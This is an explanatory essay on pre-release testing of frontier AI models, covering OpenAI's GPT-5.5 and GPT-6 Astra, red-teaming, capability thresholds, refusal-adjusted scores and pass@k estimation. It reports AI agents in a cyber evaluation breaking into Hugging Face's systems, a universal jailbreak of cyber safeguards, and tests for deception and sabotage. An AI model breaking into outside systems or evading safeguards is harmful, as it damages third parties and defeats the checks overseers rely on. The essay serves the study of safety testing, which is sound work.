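# Testing and Safeguarding Frontier AI Models Before Release

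## What happens between training and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is built. Before releasing one, the developer tests what people could do with it, builds protections against misuse and checks whether those protections work. OpenAI released the frontier model GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), lists four kinds of work done before release: evaluation under the company's safety frameworks (written policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required protections), internal and external red-teaming, targeted tests in cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners who had tried the model on real tasks.

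Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use of a model, or harmful action by the model itself. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, a separate program that reads conversations and blocks some of the answers, and the power to ban an account.

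### Three questions

OpenAI's list runs together work on three separate questions:

- What could the model do without safeguards?
- Do the safeguards hold against a determined user?
- Does the protected model still serve legitimate users?

A security engineer might ask a model to look for flaws in her company's payroll software, and a thief who wants the payroll data could type the same request. If the model finds a flaw when tested with its safeguards off, the developer knows that safeguards are needed but not yet whether they work. A model too weak to find the flaw wouldn't need a filter. Suppose the developer then adds a filter that red-teamers fail to get past in a month of trying, but it also blocks the engineer. Loosening the filter would help her, but the red-teamers would have to test it again to find out whether the change also helps the thief.

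The same split appears in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that a late version of GPT-5.5 beat all its human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could trick the model out of its refusals, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated person. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards. With six hours of expert work, it developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of defeating safeguards that works across many forbidden requests. The jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. A council of outside cybersecurity advisers told OpenAI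 that many kinds of authorised research into software flaws should stay available to ordinary users.

At the launch briefing, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, said that GPT-5.5 had undergone "extensive third-party safeguard testing" (Quartz, 2026). This was true, but one of those third parties broke the cyber safeguards in less than a working day. To assess a claim like hers, a reader needs to know which of the three questions the testers were working on and what they found.

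### The order of work

Training produces checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training. Testers mostly work on late checkpoints, because a developer that waited for the final version would have little time left to fix anything. The tested model can therefore differ from the released one. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before launch. Both differed slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to run its tests again on the released version.

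OpenAI's releases in 2026 followed roughly the order below. Other developers may arrange the work differently.

1. OpenAI checks a model before its own employees may use it. For GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model that it released on 3 September 2026, the company ran an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends and stays within the limits the developer sets.
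2. In-house teams and outside specialists measure capability on late checkpoints. They often switch the filters off, or use a checkpoint that refuses less, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
3. Engineers fit the safeguards to the results. Capability tests on GPT-5.5 drew attention to large automated searches for software flaws, and OpenAI added restrictions on that kind of work for users outside its programme for verified defenders.
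4. Red-teamers attack the safeguards, engineers repair them, and the red-teamers attack again.
5. Early-access partners try the model on their own work and report back. OpenAI gives no dates for this part of the GPT-5.5 work, only that it came before release.
6. The company decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety framework that governs its most serious risks, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
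7. The model goes out in stages, and testing continues. GPT-5.5 reached ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on 23 April. The API, through which other companies build the model into their own software, followed a day later with additional safeguards. OpenAI also launched a bounty programme in which selected researchers try to find a universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards.

Several outside groups did parts of this work for GPT-5.5, but they did not all have access to the same things. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

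| Who | What they worked on | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, biology filters off | Biological capability |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body | A representative launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Biological and cyber capability |
| UK AISI | For capability, the same two kinds of checkpoint; for safeguards, the protected model | Cyber capability, and whether the cyber safeguards hold |
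| Irregular, a security company | Version not stated | Cyber capability |
| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems | A representative checkpoint of the final model | Whether the model deceives its users or sabotages tasks |
| Expert red-teamers | The safeguards, in the cyber campaigns across successive configurations | Whether the biology and cyber safeguards hold |
| Cyber Frontier Risk Council | The boundary between permitted and restricted cyber work | Where safeguards might block legitimate defenders |
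| Nearly 200 early-access partners | A pre-release version | How the model performs in real use |

Most of the outside effort in that list went into testing capabilities. Only UK AISI and the expert red-teamers tested whether the safeguards would hold. OpenAI had the council's advice and any feedback from the partners on legitimate use.

Testers attack the safeguards and developers repair them in repeated rounds, but a model sometimes launches before the last repairs have been verified. After UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several changes and gave the institute a new version to check. That version had a configuration error, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate red-teaming campaigns. This is useful evidence, but it is self-reported and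 covers attacks OpenAI already knew about.

Test results affected how OpenAI could develop Astra, not just how it could release it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that after a few days of internal evaluations it could no longer rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical, the top level of danger in its framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as at release. OpenAI was already dealing with a July incident in which AI agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it hardened its training systems. It held back certain larger runs for longer.

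OpenAI restarted the biggest of those runs on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and said that a new round of red-teaming was still in progress, along with regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that earlier repairs still work. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

Release can be a stage of testing. GPT-5.6, which came between GPT-5.5 and Astra, began as a limited preview. OpenAI had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners. It had told officials about their participation, and it continued testing during the preview.

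OpenAI has since moved more of the review earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model improves through trial and reward. By November the company was describing three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026): research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Some do not pass on schedule, and OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as one it has held back.

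### From invited experts to government institutes

Outside testing began with invited experts. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked specialists in various fields to probe the model and report what they could get it to do. Later that year, in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to research and monitor catastrophic risks, along with a framework that still uses that name. At about the same time, the British and American governments were setting up their own testing institutes.

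OpenAI used a much broader group of external testers for GPT-4o in 2024. Its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. Over several months, they had access to snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work. A group that broad is well suited to finding unexpected problems. By GPT-5.5, external testing had become narrower and deeper, with government testers measuring specific dangerous abilities on a checkpoint that the public would never use.

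Governments have also begun to set terms, mostly voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how its practices align with a California transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026).

In November, four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, began working inside OpenAI under a closer arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their tasks. Depending on the evaluation, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, for example, is to study alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning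 run, rather than question a nearly finished chatbot.

The American government's own testing looks less secure. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its assessments. If that is right, the public will depend more heavily on developers' summaries of what the centre found. Developers have also always done much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

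### Why biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company treated GPT-5.5 as High in the first two, but the model did not reach that level in self-improvement. High is the level below Critical and means, roughly, that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI tests biology first because it judges the potential harm to be greater.

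These fields are hard to handle because they are dual-use as well as dangerous, meaning that the same knowledge has beneficial and harmful applications. A developer that forbade the whole subject would also turn away people who need help for legitimate reasons. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Madhu Sehwag, research lead at the data company Scale AI, gives the example of protein synthesis, where the same process can make a good material or a bad one. Her team put 600 such ambiguous chemistry questions to about 30 frontier models. Even when a model recognised a question as dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find that pattern.

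Cybersecurity defenders study malicious software, search for flaws and stage break-ins on networks they are responsible for. Attackers need much the same skills. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 gave novice and moderately skilled operators significant uplift in finding and exploiting flaws, meaning they did significantly better with the model than with other available resources. Irregular also warned against reading its results as a measure of success in real attacks, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards*.

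The benefits are just as concrete. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, used GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the model that uses more computing time on each answer, to analyse a dataset of 62 samples and nearly 28,000 genes. He said the work would have taken his team months. OpenAI reported his experience and, in the same announcement, told customers to expect stricter cyber filters that "some users may find annoying initially".

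A further cybersecurity risk is that a model may cause harm without an outside attacker directing it, as happened in July when agents broke into Hugging Face. For Astra, OpenAI therefore set out to guard against severe cyber harm both from malicious people using the model and from the model taking unauthorised action when nobody has asked it to do harm.

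## Deciding in advance what would be too dangerous

A developer that waits for test results before deciding what counts as dangerous will be tempted to decide that its own model isn't dangerous. Safety frameworks therefore set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous capability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) credits METR with first proposing such policies. OpenAI published its own first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in 2023, when no model was close to the capabilities it described.

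### From a feared harm to a threshold

Threat modelling turns a fear too vague to test, such as "a terrorist uses AI to start an epidemic", into something testable. The analyst names the actor, lists the steps that person would have to take, finds the one where most people fail, and asks whether the model gets the actor past it.

Finding that step matters a great deal. Suppose the payroll thief must complete five tasks, from choosing a target to getting away with the data. He has a 90% chance of managing each of four tasks, but only a 5% chance of writing an attack that works. If the tasks are independent, his overall chance is the product of the five, about 3%. A model that makes one of the easy tasks certain leaves him below 4%, while a model that raises the hard task to 50% takes him to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI reasons the same way about biology in the GPT-5.5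 system card, saying that errors compound from step to step, so one weak step can hold back a whole project.

For biological weapons, OpenAI focuses mainly on a novice attacker and divides the work into five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. It tests most heavily for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down, because a model that only recites textbooks gives a novice little that a library wouldn't. Many of its biology tests therefore require the model to work out what went wrong in a failed experiment.

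"Removes the obstacle" also needs a point of comparison. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, compares the model against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A fixed date helps because, if each model were compared only with the last one, a developer could reach a dangerous level in small steps without ever triggering a review.

OpenAI tracks a capability and sets thresholds for it only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The measurability condition is awkward because it can exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI puts some of these cases in a separate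 research category. Nuclear weapons are in that category partly because no one can study the risk fully without classified information.

The first version of the framework covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the revision, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still track it. OpenAI later included a related risk, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. It still calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

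### What the levels say

High capability amplifies existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The table summarizes the definitions for biology and cybersecurity. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers.

| OpenAI level | Actor | What the model makes possible | Feared harm | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
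| Biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond 2021 tools | More frequent attacks by non-state groups | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before outside release |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or the model working alone with tools | The expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new one | Millions of deaths, with few defences available | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |
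| Cybersecurity, High | None named | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Far more attacks of existing kinds, upsetting the balance with defenders | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before outside release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Anyone who can give the model a goal, or the model itself | Developing working zero-day attacks of every severity against many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

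In each Critical row, either of the two conditions is enough. Because of the qualifiers, though, a model can be very capable and still fall below the threshold. For example, a model that could attack many hardened systems with an occasional hint from a specialist would not meet the first cyber condition.

The High cyber level has a similar gap. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the level vague and objects that AI could massively strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. It also considers misuse a relatively low-stakes problem for models that a company serves from its own computers, because small abuses would probably come to light before serious ones and the company could withdraw the model. This is more reassuring for cybercrime than for biology, because withdrawing a model would not contain a pathogen that had already been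 released. OpenAI tracks these risks partly because some of the harm would be irreversible.

METR has offered sample thresholds that specify the harm. Its cyber example is the ability to strengthen an attacker enough to disable critical infrastructure at scale. A tester can see from this which outcome matters, whereas "automating" operations is a technique that may or may not lead to that outcome. OpenAI's second framework partly fills the gap by naming small organisations as the actors who would gain from a High-level cyber model.

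That framework also shows how loosely capability thresholds can be tied to the definition of severe harm. Its Tiers 2 and 3 repeat most of the *Preparedness Framework*'s wording for High and Critical, but its definition of severe harm starts far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The capability thresholds in both frameworks are expert judgements about where a model would start to make a serious difference, not results of a calculation of expected deaths.

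Other developers set different thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 level covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 level concerns stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its September 2025 framework, a model reached the biological threshold if it could help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A similar test applied to high-impact cyberattacks. Meta's 2025 framework started from catastrophic scenarios and called for halting development if a model would uniquely enable one. xAI's 2025 policy instead set a limit for models with safeguards in place, which were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted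 requests. This limit measures whether safeguards work, so a very dangerous model could meet it.

Companies also draw on one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risks, and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

### Crossed, not ruled out, or treated as crossed

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it deliberately chose the word "treating" to say that it was treating the model as High in biology and cybersecurity. A developer may choose to apply safeguards even without evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, because it can't rule out that the model has. This choice is called a precautionary designation.

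The choice comes up often because most tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to coach a novice through a much harder one, so a low score is evidence against High capability. A high score shows only that the model can answer questions. The novice still has to understand the answers, get materials and do the work by hand. OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that a strong result doesn't establish that the model has reached it. It also says it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence.

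The GPT-5.5 card contains several of these judgements. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High. For biology, it continued a precaution already in force for GPT-5.4. For cybersecurity, it treated the model as High and tried to rule out Critical by giving it a great deal of computing time to attack widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working critical-severity attack against any of the tested projects in their standard configurations.

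Even that exclusion is provisional. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation (trying to draw out the most a model can do) as a lower bound on capability, because someone may later find better prompts or tools. "Ruled out" therefore means that competent people tried hard to elicit the capability and failed, and how much weight the result deserves depends on how hard they tried.

OpenAI at first had not ruled out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Within a month, after seeing the model build working attacks on hardened software, it concluded that Astra had crossed that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the same rating for a specialist model released to vetted customers in November.

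Dangerous biological capabilities can't be tested as directly as cyber ones. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether the attack works, but nobody should make a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps. Researchers can instead study harmless laboratory tasks and reason from those. On this evidence alone, I expect biological designations to stay precautionary for longer than cyber ones.

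By assuming that a model may be dangerous, a developer can prepare before the evidence is complete. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, 2025). The following February, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. If it had waited for proof, it would not have started building filters until it already had a dangerous model.

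The drawback is that legitimate users face restrictions designed for a capability the model may not have. The label is also imprecise, because a model that narrowly missed being ruled out of the High category gets the same designation as one just below Critical. Readers who want to know how dangerous the models are have to look at the underlying results.

### Turning a threshold into a score

Because no test directly measures "meaningful help to a novice", developers choose indicative thresholds, which are scores on particular tests that count as evidence, though not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, staff set the indicative scores in advance and run the automated tests on every covered model. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical. The group can also ask for slower, more expensive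 evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

A common way to choose the score is to give the test to people. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared the model with four different human baselines:

| Test | Human baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio | Median expert in the field | 22.1% |
| 108 open-ended questions on published laboratory protocols | Consensus of PhD scientists, 19 of whom took part | 54% |
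| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, written with Gryphon Scientific | Consensus of experts | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 36.4% |

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because the tests differ in difficulty and format. The choice of baseline also matters, since a model that outscores just over half the specialists beats the median but can still fall well short of the 80th percentile. With only 12 people in the sample, the 80th percentile depends on roughly the third-best score, which could have been noticeably different in another group of 12. GPT-5.5 beat the median on the virology questions and fell short of the consensus on the published protocols, so a summary could correctly say either that it "matched experts" or that it didn't.

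All of these baselines also differ from the High threshold, because they measure experts working without the model, while the threshold concerns a novice who has its help. OpenAI has to assume that a model with expert-level answers could pass enough of that expertise on to a novice. That assumption is sensibly cautious, but testing it would require a study with actual novices.

Some tests have no obvious human equivalent. In one, GPT-5.5 received five similar protein designs and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one did, though the model wasn't told that. Picking one design at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern. It hypothesised that a real shift in capability would come when success at individual steps passed a relatively high level, since failures compound over a long project. This supports a demanding cut-off, but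 it doesn't explain why the cut-off should be 50% rather than 40% or 60%.

A second test asked the model to design DNA sequences that bind well to certain proteins, and compared the results with those of a freely available design program. OpenAI set the threshold at the model winning 80% of the comparisons. Free software is a sensible baseline, because a model that can't beat it adds little to what anyone can already do. The card doesn't give a similar reason for choosing 80%.

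### Who may move the line

These two cut-offs have changed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 30% for protein binding and 90% for DNA design as figures used in the past, while the GPT-5.5 card gives 50% and 80%. The 30% cut-off for binding is stricter than 50%, because a weaker performance is enough to raise the alarm, but the 90% cut-off for DNA design is more lenient than 80%. A model that scored 40% on binding and won 85% of the DNA comparisons would cross only the DNA cut-off under the GPT-5.5 card's figures and only the binding cut-off under the past figures in the Astra card.

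The score that triggers a cut-off can also rise from one release to the next while the published number stays the same. For general biochemistry, OpenAI decided in advance to investigate further if a model improved by 30% over the previous one. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, up from 30.97% for GPT-5.4, a much smaller gain. But because each model is compared only with the one before it, four successive gains of 10 percentage points would add up to 40 without triggering an investigation. The fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

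Critics see a conflict of interest because the company that wants to release a model also defines what would stop the release, chooses the tests, sets the passing scores and can change any of them. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this as a loss, since the lower levels let readers place a model on a scale and see it climbing. The essay also questions whether the threshold for High cyber capability is too high. OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came only about seven months after the first it treated as High, which lends this concern some weight.

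The Critical level exposed a bigger weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and the text called for a halt to development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition. The threshold did make the company slow down, but OpenAI was still writing the standard for a Critical model when it already had one.

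The case for letting developers revise their thresholds is still strong, because threat models contain mistakes and tests become less informative over time. OpenAI stopped reporting school- and college-level hacking challenges because models had become too good at them. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training and built a newer set from recently disclosed flaws. Keeping the old test for consistency would have provided no useful information. Revisions can also improve a framework. The same essay that lamented the loss of the lower levels judged the 2025 biology thresholds stronger and clearer than the ones they replaced.

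A changed cut-off is not in itself evidence of bad faith. To judge the change, a reader needs its date, the reason for it, and the new model's result against both the old and new cut-offs. The change is much easier to defend if the developer made it before seeing the result.

OpenAI's framework already applies a version of this discipline elsewhere. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm what happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The same requirement to announce and justify changes would suit a move from 50% to 30%, or from 80% to 90%.

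## Setting up a capability test and reading its score

OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge has an indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 63.33% and 90%, which differ in how they count the questions the model refused to answer. Anyone who compares a score with a threshold therefore needs to know which checkpoint the testers used, whether it could refuse, which tools and how much computing power it had, how many attempts counted, and which people they compared it with.

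Most of these choices affect elicitation, which testers carry out through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. If they do it badly, a dangerous model looks safe, and they can't detect the error from the score.

### Which version to test

Capability can change between two checkpoints of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports tests of two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later one did better in cybersecurity and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A published result should therefore name the checkpoint. A developer that keeps training after the tests should rerun at least those where the model came close to a threshold.

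The tester also has to deal with refusals, which are most common on the questions that matter for a dangerous-capability test. Switching off the external filters helps, but the model may still refuse. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off, and the model answered nearly all the written questions. But when the work involved using protein-design software, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few remaining runs.

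A more thorough solution is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained without most refusals. CAISI's testers had something similar for GPT-5.5, a checkpoint with reduced refusals that they used when the launch version declined. Testing a helpful-only model shows what someone could get by stealing the model or jailbreaking it very successfully.

Helpful-only versions don't always score higher than ordinary ones. On one protein-prediction test, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. Training a model not to refuse can change other things about it, and two runs of the same test can differ by chance. OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores, which is sensible when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

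### Counting the questions a model refused

If the tester has only the ordinary model, the remaining option is to correct the score for refusals afterwards. There is more than one way to calculate this refusal-adjusted score. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI gives the percentages 63.33% and 90%. The counts in the table are calculated from those percentages, assuming that Astra answered each question once and that the 16-question gap between the two scores consists of refusals that earned no credit.

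| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Correct answers | Score | What the figure is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.33% | Estimating what a user gets from this version without trying to get round its refusals |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% | Estimating underlying ability, if the refused questions are no harder than the others |
| Count them as correct | 54 of 60 | 90% | Setting an upper limit, so that a score below the threshold really does count as a low one |

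The 80% threshold corresponds to 48 correct answers, so Astra would have needed to get ten of the 16 refused questions right. With four options per question, blind guessing would have added about four correct answers, for a total of 42, or 70%. If Astra knew as much about the refused questions as about the rest, it would have passed comfortably. The 90% doesn't prove that Astra has expert-level tacit knowledge, but a precautionary policy would keep the safeguards in place because the test can't rule it out.

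Counting refusals as correct makes the adjusted score a poor measure of progress. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%, so a developer can raise the score just by making the model more cautious. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than new ability.

Other testers use "corrected" for a different calculation. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, while OpenAI counts them as correct. On SecureBio's 322 virology questions, SecureBio gave Astra a refusal-corrected score of 57.8%, and OpenAI published a refusal-adjusted score of 63.11%. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's raw score of 55.78% gives about 60.2%, so roughly half of the gap comes from the formula and the rest from differences in the model version, the settings or chance.

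Leaving refusals out also has a weakness, because the model's refusals then determine which questions count. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of work with human pathogens after refusing more than 90% of the questions. Nobody can tell from the few it answered how it would have done on the rest. A tester who publishes a corrected score should always publish the refusal rate beside it.

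Both formulas also assume that a refusal contains no answer. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. A program that searches for the words "I can't help with that" would count all of those runs as refusals, so someone has to read at least a sample of the transcripts.

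### Tools and computing time

A language model on its own only produces text. To test it on real work, testers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue. For hacking challenges, OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common security tools installed. SecureBio gives it a programming environment and specialist biology software.

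A poor scaffold can hide ability. GPT-5.5 sometimes reasoned well about a biology task but lost marks for a simple mistake, such as wrong indentation in its submitted script. A person working with the model could fix that in seconds. The test itself may also be at fault. OpenAI dropped a set of research questions from its self-improvement tests after a review found that some could not be solved under test conditions.

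Computing time matters more as models improve. Testers usually limit it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a short, self-contained hacking task and 100 million for each attempt at a simulated network attack. OpenAI reports that the model's performance was still rising at those limits. UK AISI's scores therefore describe GPT-5.5 with that many tokens, and someone who pays for more should expect better results.

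When a model fails a task, the testers know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and budget they used. An attacker may have months to find a better set-up, which is one reason to treat every capability result as a lower bound.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the budget matters. They ran up to 12 models on seven tests, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones on some of them. They also let each model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and submit more than one answer. The effect depended heavily on the test:

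| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

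Models varied widely around the first two averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, a tester who used the normal budget would have missed a lot of ability in mathematics and almost none in medicine. Cybersecurity looks more like mathematics, since all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, so a small fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

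Evaluators can still have good reasons to use a small budget. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because it wants to compare new models with old ones and because recent models succeed too often without the limit for it to calculate a trend. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks every time. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time, so the capped result alone would have understated what the model could reliably do.

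McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing power instead of a single score. The high end of the curve shows what a well-funded group could do, and the low end shows what almost anyone could afford to do. A curve that has levelled off is only somewhat more reassuring than one that is still climbing, because a time limit or a scaffold that handles long tasks badly can also flatten it.

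### How many attempts to allow

Models don't give the same answer every time, so testers have to decide whether to report the typical attempt or the best of several. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@5 is the chance of success for someone who can try five times and keep the attempt that works.

The difference can be large. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 small problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Their paper also gives the standard way to estimate pass@k. The tester runs n attempts at a task, where n is at least as large as k, counts the c successes, and calculates:

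pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a random batch of k contains no success, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one. If the test has many tasks, the tester averages the result over them.

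Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 9/10, or 10%. For k = 5, there are 252 possible batches, of which 126 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 50%. Calculating 1 − 0.9⁵ from the 10% success rate gives only 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, with results that are too low on average.

The estimate is unreliable when it rests on few attempts. With ten attempts, a single lucky success raises pass@5 from 0% to 50%, and a second raises it to 78%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula needs independent attempts and a number of attempts, n, that is reasonably large compared with k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each professional hacking challenge for GPT-5.5 and reported pass@12, which does little to average out luck. Attempts also aren't independent if the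 model can carry notes from one to the next.

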